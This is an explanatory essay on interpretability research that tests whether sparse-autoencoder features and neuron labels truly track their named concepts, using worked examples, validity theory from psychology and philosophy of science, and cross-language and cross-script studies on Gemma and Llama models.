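# Testing what a model's internal feature tracks: agreement across inputs, modalities, training runs and architectures

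## What is an internal feature, and what does it mean that it tracks a concept?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. Much of the work consists of finding units in a trained network that respond to something a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or the days of the week, and naming each one. Researchers call the unit a feature and the name its label. An analysis of a large model can find millions of features, and another AI model usually writes the labels, so a wrong label easily goes unnoticed. A claim that a feature tracks a concept means that the feature is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent, across all the inputs the claim covers.

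### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, called activations, and each later layer computes a new list from the previous one. Each position in a layer's list belongs to one neuron, and people say the neuron fires on a token when its activation for that token is above zero.

A list of neuron activations is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. A concept doesn't have to line up with one of these axes and can instead correspond to a direction that combines many neurons in fixed proportions. The dot product measures how far an activation vector points along that direction. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

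Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are a problem for early work, which looked for one neuron per concept. In a leading explanation, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern of activity across several neurons. These directions overlap, but they rarely interfere with each other because most concepts are absent from most inputs.

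A neuron can also respond to several concepts without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating a set of perfectly separate directions away from the neuron axes also makes every neuron respond partly to several concepts.

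### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding the slanted directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. It takes an activation vector h and computes two things:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature. The dot product of row i with h, plus an offset from b_enc, gives feature i a raw score. In the simplest version σ turns negative scores into zeros and leaves the others alone (a ReLU), so z holds one non-negative activation per feature, most of them zero. W_dec has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction in activation space, and the whole set of columns is the dictionary. The reconstruction ĥ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant b_dec. Training minimises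 a loss that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write in this form:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · L_reg(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity in z, often the sum of its entries, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Neither term measures whether the entries of z are meaningful. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

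In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons and three features, cooking, law and chess, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. The rows of W_enc are the same three vectors, and the offsets are zero. A text about chess gives h = (−2.9, −4.2). The raw scores are −2.9, −4.2 and 0.6 × 2.9 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.1, and setting the negative scores to zero gives z = (0, 0, 5.1). The reconstruction is 5.1 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3.06, −4.08), which is off by 0.16 on the first neuron and 0.12 on the second, for a squared error of 0.04. With α = 0.01 and a penalty on the sum of z, the sparsity term adds 0.051. The first neuron's value goes up for cooking and down for chess.

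This arrangement represents three concepts with two neurons, and it can fail when two of the concepts occur together. A recipe for a chessboard cake, with cooking at strength 2 and chess at strength 5, gives h = (2 − 3, 0 − 4) = (−1, −4). The raw scores are −1, −4 and 3.8. The cooking feature stays at zero although the text is a recipe, the chess feature is 3.8 instead of 5, and the squared error rises to 2.56. So a feature can be inactive while the activations still carry its concept.

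### Directions from a difference of means

Researchers label an SAE's features after finding them, whereas the other common method starts from the label. A researcher collects inputs with the concept and inputs without it, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction, and its dot product with any new activation vector gives a score for the concept.

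It can work very well. CLaS-Bench tests methods for pushing a model to answer in a chosen language. The difference of plain activations scored 84.5 on it and a version built from SAE features scored 42.3, according to Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They add that the two versions acted on different layers, so the SAE may not have caused the gap.

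The weakness is that the vector contains everything that differs between the two sets. In the toy layer, suppose the chess texts average (−3, −4) and the comparison texts, all recipes, average (5, 0). The difference is (−8, −4). We can compare it with known directions using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product. The difference vector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the chess direction and −0.89 with the cooking direction. A researcher would label it "chess", but the label "not cooking" fits equally well.

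### How a feature gets its label

The usual way to label an SAE feature or a neuron is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the excerpts on which the feature or neuron fires most strongly, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) brought the cost down to about $200 per million features. It also scored each label by detection, in which a second model is given the label and some excerpts and predicts which excerpts the feature fires on.

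Examples that strongly activate a feature aren't enough to label it, because many descriptions fit them. One feature in the work of Paulo and colleagues fires strongly on text about buffers. Their two attempts at a label suggest three possible descriptions: something that shields, separation in space or time, and the letters "buff". All three fit a phrase like "a buffer zone between the two armies", so we need other texts, such as the invented ones below, to distinguish them.

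| Text | "something that shields" | "separation in space or time" | the letters "buff" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a buffer zone between the two armies | active | active | active |
| the vaccine shields children from measles | active | inactive | inactive |
| two weeks passed between the operations | inactive | active | inactive |
| he is a film buff | inactive | inactive | active |

Given only the top examples, the explainer model wrote a label about something that separates, shields or protects, which reached a detection accuracy of 0.74. Given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote a label that covers spatial and temporal separation as well as "buffs" and the television series "Buffy", and accuracy rose to 0.93. Because the second label joins its parts with "or", its score doesn't show whether a label naming only the letters "buff" would have done as well.

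Sampling more widely does not always give a better label. For another feature, the top examples gave a label about food and leftovers with an accuracy of 0.89, while the wider sample gave a vague sentence about prepositions that scored 0.54, close to chance. Recent pipelines combine top examples with a wider sample. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer gets up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. A different model then tests the label, partly on texts where the feature does not fire but a similar one does. A more basic reason to distrust coherent top examples is a 2021 result, recounted in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, in which random directions gave coherent-looking top examples about as often as trained neurons did.

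A label can also be true and still fail to single out its feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 distinct labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with another feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". This overlap probably overstates the problem, since many of the features came from the same few areas of grammar and the 101 were spread over 18 layers, where one would expect the same concept to recur. Still, according to the experts' notes, one "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra and another in scientific writing, a difference the label omits.

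### Two ways to fail at tracking

A feature can fail to track a concept in two ways. It can fire when the concept is absent, and the rate of this error is the share of the feature's firings where that happens. It can also fail to fire when the concept is present, and the rate of this error is the share of the concept's occurrences that the feature misses. Top examples, the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, give evidence only about the first error rate, and only for strong activations.

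Bricken and colleagues measured both error rates for a feature they labelled "Arabic script", which is easy to check because the script has its own character codes. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. So the first error rate, the share of firings on other tokens, is 19%. That is low for a concept this rare. A feature that fired on every Arabic token and on one in a thousand others would be wrong in more than 40% of its firings. The rate also depends heavily on the activation threshold. Only 25% of the weakest activations are on Arabic script, compared with 98% of those above a strength of 5.

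The feature also fails to activate on some Arabic text, notably the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature activates instead. Correlation summarizes both kinds of error in a number between −1 and 1, which reaches 1 when two quantities rise and fall in strict proportion. The correlation between the feature's activation and a computed score for Arabic script was 0.74. Correlation can also compare features from different models, because it needs only the same inputs, whereas cosine similarity needs two directions in the same space.

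Labels with excellent scores can do badly on both counts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 GPT-2 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64% of the strings that their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the strings on which the neurons fired. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall. These names are swapped if the neuron is treated as a detector of the concept, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does for SAE features.) A neuron labeled "days of the week" did not fire on an instance of "Thursday" but did fire on "Philadelphia". The labels scored well because each was tested on only ten excerpts, five of them top examples and five random. If a neuron fires on "2000" but not "2001", and its label reads "2000 and 2001", a random excerpt will almost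 never contain "2001", so the test is unlikely to reveal the error.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied SAE features rather than neurons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, they measured how often a feature fails to fire on text like its known examples, without relying on labels. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with near-perfect interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for other real examples, so most failures came from the features rather than from poor generated texts. The 82 features are only 6% of the 1,347, but nearly four fifths of the original sample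 had already been excluded, mainly rare features and ones that did not fire on shortened excerpts.

Absorption is one known reason a feature stays at zero when its concept is present. The sparsity term penalizes every active feature, so when a specific feature such as "algebra" fires, the SAE reduces the penalty by leaving the general "maths" feature at zero.

### Whether the model uses the feature

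A feature can track a concept perfectly without affecting the model's output. The SAE learns from activations alone, so it may pick up a pattern in the data that the model never uses. Most researchers therefore also ask that changing the feature should change the output as its label would lead us to expect.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution by subtracting feature i's activation times its direction from h, then lets the model continue running. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction, because that would also remove the reconstruction error and make the feature's own effect hard to isolate. Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations or holds the feature at a high value. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. Holding the feature at its maximum while the model continued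 a list of numbers also had an effect consistent with the label.

An edit of almost any size will change something, so its effect should be compared with that of a control edit. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ablated features that their analysis had linked to a particular output word. For each one, they also ablated a control feature that had no such link but was active in the same layer and at the same position. Ablating the linked feature changed the word's score more than ablating the control did in 88 to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model.

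A feature's effect on the output does not always match the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, yet a label based on the inputs that activate it reached a detection score of only 0.6. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the GPT-2 neurons carried the concepts in their labels through to the output.

### Four ways to vary the test

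Competing labels for a feature all fit the examples that suggested them, so a useful test changes something for which the labels predict different activations. The easiest thing to change is the input, by using new wordings, other languages, or texts that contain the concept without its usual vocabulary. If the model takes images, one can also change the modality and show it a picture of the concept. A feature for the letters "buff" should not activate on a photograph of a buffer zone.

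To test a feature across training runs, researchers retrain the SAE or the model itself from another random seed and look for the feature's closest counterpart. Bricken and colleagues found a match for their Arabic feature in a second model with a different seed, with a correlation of 0.91, but many features do not reappear even when only the SAE's seed changes. The largest change is to another architecture, a model with different components or a different size, which may have no counterpart.

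## Why would agreement between tests be evidence?

Psychologists have a similar problem. They can't observe a child's honesty directly, so they measure it in several ways, such as ratings by classmates and word-association tests, and check whether the results agree. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two conditions under which agreement supports the claim that a test measures the trait it is named after. The first, convergent validity, is that different ways of measuring the same trait give correlated results. The second, discriminant validity, is that a measure does not correlate too strongly with measures of other traits.

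### Convergent and discriminant tests

Their classic case of a discriminant failure is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its subtests correlated modestly with one another, at 0.23 to 0.31, but correlated at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of a mental-alertness test. Since the subtests agreed more with measures of general ability than with each other, there was little reason to think that social intelligence was separate from general ability.

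Tests can also agree because they share a method. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. The ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association measure of honesty. Perhaps classmates who liked a child rated everything about that child highly. Because any score reflects both the trait and the method, Campbell and Fiske asked researchers to measure several traits, each with several methods.

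For a feature, the concept corresponds to the trait and the form of the input to the method. The table gives average activations for three made-up features that a researcher has labelled "fear".

| Fear in text | Fear in pictures | Anger in text | Anger in pictures | Label that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | fear |
| 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 | strong emotion |
| 4.2 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.2 | emotional writing |

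Researchers who test only inputs about fear can't tell whether a feature tracks fear or strong emotion in general, and if they test only text, they can't tell whether it tracks strong emotion or emotional writing. They also need to compare the labelled concept with ones close to it, because finding that a supposed fear feature doesn't activate on recipes rules out very little.

*Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), has a good example of a discriminant test in interpretability. They had labelled some neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as curve detectors. When they showed the network artificial curves, each neuron fired only near its expected orientation, and it did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated an image that activated one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started.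 *Zoom In* also gives other evidence for the label, including a curve-detecting computation that they could identify in the network's weights.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends the same pair of checks for benchmark scores. Reasoning scores, for instance, should correlate with working-memory scores but not with social-intelligence scores.

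### How much three passes are worth

Passing a test supports a label to the extent that the feature would probably have failed if the label were wrong. Suppose the label "fear" has a 0.3 probability of being right, and that otherwise the feature follows a surface cue, such as exclamation marks. We test the feature on English paraphrases, French translations and film dialogue. If the label is right, the feature passes each test with probability 0.9. If the feature follows exclamation marks, it passes a test only when the texts contain enough of them, which happens with probability 0.3.

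If the three tests are independent, so that exclamation marks in one set of texts tell us nothing about the other sets, then Bayes' rule gives the probability of the label after three passes:

0.3 × 0.9³ / (0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.3³) = 0.2187 / 0.2376 ≈ 0.92

The first pass raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.56, the second to 0.79 and the third to 0.92. It rises this much mainly because a false hypothesis would pass all three tests with a probability of only 0.3³, or 0.027. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, states the general rule that if m independent methods each fail with probability p, they all fail together with probability pᵐ, which shrinks quickly as m grows. He calls a result robust if it stays the same across such methods.

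Now suppose that one language model wrote all three sets of texts and gave them all the same punctuation. In the extreme case the three tests always pass or fail together, so three passes carry no more information than one:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56

Ten more tests of this kind would leave the probability at 0.56. (If only the cue is shared, and a correctly labelled feature can still fail each test separately, the result is lower still, about 0.51.)

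Wimsatt warns that failures of independence are hard to notice, and gives an example from evolutionary biology. Biologists with different views built twelve mathematical models, almost all of which implied that selection between groups should rarely matter. M. J. Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection had large effects. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five models included all five.

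The same arithmetic explains why discriminant tests matter. Suppose two labels, "fear" and "strong emotion", start out equally likely. We expect the feature to fire on frightened text in any language under either label, so passing any number of such tests leaves the probability of each label at 0.5. Now suppose the feature does not fire on angry text, and that this result has a probability of 0.9 under "fear" and 0.1 under "strong emotion". This one result raises the probability of "fear" to 0.9.

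### Which differences between tests matter

Two tests can be more or less independent of each other. Campbell and Fiske describe a scale that runs from reliability, the agreement of two very similar measurements, to validity, the agreement of two very different ones. Retraining an SAE on the same activations with a new seed is near the reliability end, while switching from text to pictures is much closer to the validity end.

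Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, doubts that independence is the right measure. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jostling in water. He found the same motion in pollen from other plants, so the unusual shape of the first grains was not the cause. He then found it in powdered minerals, which ruled out a life force as the cause. These experiments shared most of their equipment and could have gone wrong for the same reasons, so they were far from independent. On Schupbach's account, they still added support because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

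This advice helps a researcher choose which test of a feature to run next. Suppose the label "fear" has a 0.56 probability of being right after the three tests with shared punctuation. The researcher deletes every exclamation mark from the texts and runs them again. The new test overlaps almost completely with the old ones, but if the feature passes with probability 0.9 when the label is right and 0.05 when it follows exclamation marks, a pass raises the label's probability to 0.96 and a failure lowers it to 0.12. Someone has to think of exclamation marks before running this test, whereas varied tests can catch a cue that nobody suspected.

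Philosophers have also found that more varied evidence sometimes gives less support. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, analyses a simplified version of a model by Bovens and Hartmann. In this model, a reliable source is always correct, and an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.3, each source has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives a positive report with probability 0.2. Two positive reports raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.68 if they come from separate sources, and to 0.76 if they come from the same source. The same source gives more support because an unreliable source would probably have contradicted itself, so its consistency is evidence that it is reliable.

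Claveau objects that real instruments usually err in a consistent way. If a researcher computes a correlation from flawed data, running the same command again gives the same answer and adds nothing. When Claveau changes the model to allow for this, fully independent sources give more support than fully dependent ones, but between these extremes more independence can reduce support. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent. Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, find exceptions in a smaller range of cases. Claveau and Grenier find even more exceptions and call the principle at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

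Claveau's version seems to fit features better. Under fixed settings, a model and its SAE give the same activation each time they process the same text, so getting the same result again is not evidence that the label is right.

### What each change can rule out

| What changes | What agreement can rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | The feature detects a particular word | It follows a topic or tone that the new wording keeps |
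| The language or script | It detects a spelling or a piece of a word | It follows punctuation or subject matter that survives translation |
| The modality, from text to pictures | It detects something found only in writing | It follows something that accompanies the concept in both media |
| The SAE's seed | It is an accident of one dictionary | The label, since the new SAE analyses the same activations |
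| The model's seed | It is an accident of one model's training | The label, or a coincidence in the training data |
| The architecture | It is a quirk of one design | The label, or a coincidence in shared training data |

A discriminant test can accompany any of these changes. It changes the concept while keeping as much else as possible the same, to check whether the label is too broad or names something that merely occurs alongside the true cause.

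Changing the input can help a researcher choose between labels, but retraining the SAE mostly can't. If a feature labelled "separation in space or time" actually tracks the letters "buff", a new SAE may well contain a feature that tracks them too. The two features would match very closely, even though the label would be wrong for both.

Failed tests are also informative. Wimsatt's method includes finding out where a result stops holding and explaining why. A feature that fires for fear in English and French but never in Thai may need a narrower label. Or the model may handle Thai badly, which a researcher can check separately.

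### Shared features and correct labels

People often confuse the claim that neural networks in general learn the same features with the claim that the label on a particular feature is right. Olah and colleagues stated a version of the general claim, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.) They described the claim as speculative and their evidence as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in several image networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They did not know whether such simple visual features were typical or exceptional.

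Universality could be true while many labels are wrong. *Zoom In* gives the example of a neuron for fur texture and a neuron for the body of a dog, whose activations could correlate strongly across ordinary photographs even though they detect different things. If every image network had a fur neuron and researchers labelled each one "dog", the neurons would match across networks and the label would be wrong in all of them. To establish universality, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterise a feature carefully and then show that the same feature, not just a correlated one, appears in other models.

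A label can also be right for a feature that only one model has. A model trained on chess games might have a feature for a particular opening, and its absence from a model trained on recipes is no evidence against the label.

The general claim also depends on whether "feature" means a neuron, a direction or an element of an SAE's dictionary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also lists components of circuits as a meaning. For example, two models could represent fear along similar directions, while one model's SAE has a single feature for fear and the other's has separate features for panic and dread. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is broader, since it concerns whole representations rather than single features.

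### Where agreement can come from

When a feature reappears in several models, the most interesting possible cause is the structure of the world. Dogs differ from cats in many ways at once, so a network that has to predict or classify things benefits from a feature that separates them. Agreement that arises this way is good evidence that the feature reflects something real. It supports the feature's label only if other tests have separated the labelled concept from things that regularly occur with it, because those correlations, such as the one between dogs and fur, are also part of the world's structure.

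Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share training data. Many language models learn from much the same web pages, so they could pick up the same coincidences. If most frightened characters in those pages appear in horror stories, several models might have a feature for horror fiction that a researcher labels "fear". The feature would match across all of them, but that would not be evidence that it tracks fear rather than horror fiction. A model trained on different texts would be a better check.

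Agreement can also come from shared design. Two language models that split words into the same tokens may both have features for the same word fragments, while a model that reads single characters might not. The match is then evidence about the effects of that design, not about whether the features' label is correct.

The shared cause can also lie outside the models, in the method of analysis. Researchers may train the same kind of SAE on each model, with the same penalty, and then use one language model to write the labels, the test texts and the scores. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had the same problem, because much of the agreement came from how the traits were measured. Researchers can estimate part of this effect by running the same analysis on networks with random, untrained weights. Those networks have learned nothing, so only agreement beyond the level they show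 could be evidence about trained models. This control misses mistakes that the labelling model makes only on trained networks, so a second labelling model or a person has to check for those separately.

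## Does the feature follow the concept through other wordings, languages and scripts?

Text is the easiest thing to vary, and a label based on only one kind of text can be badly wrong. In an early study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they opened with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In novels, they described a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each collection suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

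Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether a set held top examples or a random draw. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random draws. But across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

The main explanation is that the four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. The furthest sentences in another collection come from a different part of the space. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

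Some neurons did carry a consistent signal. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within one collection, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, still far above the chance rate for all four. The words that showed this pattern most often were common ones such as "can" and "is", so these neurons were far from tracking a concept.

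They advised testing interpretations on several datasets. But a failure on a new dataset doesn't show what went wrong, because datasets such as Quora and Wikipedia differ in topic, style and sentence length. Changing one property while holding the others fixed is more informative.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

Serbian lets researchers change a sentence's script without changing its words, because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, wrote 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne ran them through five of Google's Gemma 3 models and listed the SAE features that were active at the last token of each sentence. According to Karne, the two scripts have no tokens in common (punctuation is presumably an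 exception), so features for particular word pieces shouldn't be active in both.

The measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of features that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sentences each activate 50 features and share 36, together they activate 50 + 50 − 36 = 64 different features. Their overlap is 36/64, or about 0.56, where identical sets would score 1.

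Averaged over models and layers, the same sentence in the two Serbian scripts scored 0.58, and a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script scored about 0.54. Changing both script and wording gave 0.47. Even unrelated sentences overlap somewhat, because some features fire on most text and many sentences end in the same full stop. As a control, unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts scored 0.28. The gap between related pairs and controls was wider in larger models. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the same sentence in two scripts scored 0.65 and unrelated sentences about 0.21.

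Thirty sentences is a small sample. A follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 professionally translated sentences and added Russian, which allows a change of language without a change of script. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged but only 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest. The table gives the mean overlap across all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B.

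| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | an English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | the same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

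Karne also reports that the overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The fair comparison with the random overlap of 0.13 is the mean, 0.39. A text activates about 22 features in a middle layer, so an overlap of 0.39 means roughly 12 shared features, and 0.13 means about five. This is good evidence that many features respond to something that survives translation.

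In both studies, changing the script disturbed the features less than paraphrasing did, so the model's features depend more on the choice of words than on the alphabet. The comparison is imperfect, because the larger study measured the effect of script in Serbian and the effect of wording in English. A paraphrase can also shift the meaning slightly, which a transliteration can't. The gap may be small in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the mean overlap was 0.48 for script and stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 across layers for wording. Karne did rule out token count as a confound. The Cyrillic version of a sentence usually has more tokens than the Latin one, but this difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

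A high overlap between sets doesn't show that any one feature is stable. If 12 of 22 features survive the change from English to Russian, the feature a researcher cares about could be among the other ten. Averaging over many sentences doesn't help, because the average overlap would be about the same whether half of the features survived every translation and the rest never did, or every feature survived half of the time. Someone who wants to monitor a model with a single feature needs to know how often that feature survives translation.

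### What happens to the labels in Serbian

Karne's follow-up therefore also checks individual features and their labels. It starts with features that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and takes their labels, written by Claude Sonnet, from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Another model then discarded every label that described surface form, such as a script or a punctuation mark, rather than content. If "Olympic athletes" is the right label for a feature that fires on an English sentence about an Olympic athlete, the feature should also fire on the Serbian version. The table shows how often the remaining features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

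| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on an average of 30.1% of the Serbian sentences, about four times the English rate. The same features were inactive on about 95% of unrelated sentences, so they weren't activating on everything.

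The factor of four partly reflects how Karne chose the features. Each feature had to fire on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so it was also likely to fire on the English paraphrase and the Russian original. Karne therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper bound. The Serbian miss rate is only about twice the Russian rate. The comparison between the Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither script to choose the features. The miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin at layer 53, with no clear difference at layer 16.

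Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text a model saw most in training. About 40 to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl are in English, 6 to 7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian. One estimate puts Serbian script use at 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. This ordering fits the miss rates. But these figures are for the web, not Gemma's training data, and three is not many languages from which to infer a trend.

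When a feature fires on some versions of a sentence but not others, either the firing or the failure to fire can be the error. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The label seems to name the right concept but leave out a limit on where the feature works. Another feature, labelled "emergency preparedness", also fired on every version of its sentence except the Cyrillic one, but the sentence was about negotiators and the unclear demands of some prisoners. If the label were right, the feature should hardly have fired on that sentence in any language, so firing in English, Russian and Serbian Latin was the error, and not firing in Cyrillic was correct.

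Cases like the negotiators are common. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described their features' top examples, but that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. If that share holds at layer 53, perhaps 17 points of the 30.1% miss rate were failures to fire on the labelled concept. This estimate is rough because the sample covered four layers and Karne was the only judge. The English miss rate would need the same correction, but Karne didn't check English misses by hand, so we don't know whether the factor of four would go up or down.

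A high miss rate can come from an inaccurate label rather than a faulty feature. A feature fires whenever its score passes a threshold, and some description may predict this accurately, such as "athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic" or something about disputes and crises. The label is a guess at that description, based on the feature's strongest examples, which in most pipelines are mainly in English. Changing the language tests the guess on inputs that weren't used to write it. Two labelling models can agree and still have this problem. Labels by Gemini Flash Lite, a smaller Google model, gave nearly the same ratio between scripts at every layer.

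The miss rates are also averages over many features. At layer 53, Karne had 946 content labels and 1,392 feature-sentence pairs, or about one and a half sentences per feature. This is enough to show that labels in general are unreliable in Serbian, but not whether a particular label is. Testing a particular label would require many Serbian sentences about the same concept.

### Grammar across languages

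Grammatical concepts are convenient for this test because linguists have already annotated them in many languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used annotated sentences in 23 languages to look for features for number, gender, tense and similar concepts. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers built for those 23 languages.

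For each concept in each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations in the model's middle layer. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the probe's score. For the basic estimate, they compared a sentence containing the concept with a similar one without it, and multiplied the difference in the feature's activation by the slope of the probe's score with respect to that activation. They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared these sets between languages.

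The overlap reached 50%, or about 21 of 32 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender, which an average overlap can't show. The overlaps were similar in the two models for most concepts, so a balanced mix of languages in training doesn't seem necessary for this overlap.

Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a discriminant test and found that different concepts shared, on average, only 13.9% of their multilingual features. Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, but many words mark both, as the French pronoun "il" does. A model could reasonably have a feature for masculine singular forms, though a label that mentioned only gender would be wrong.

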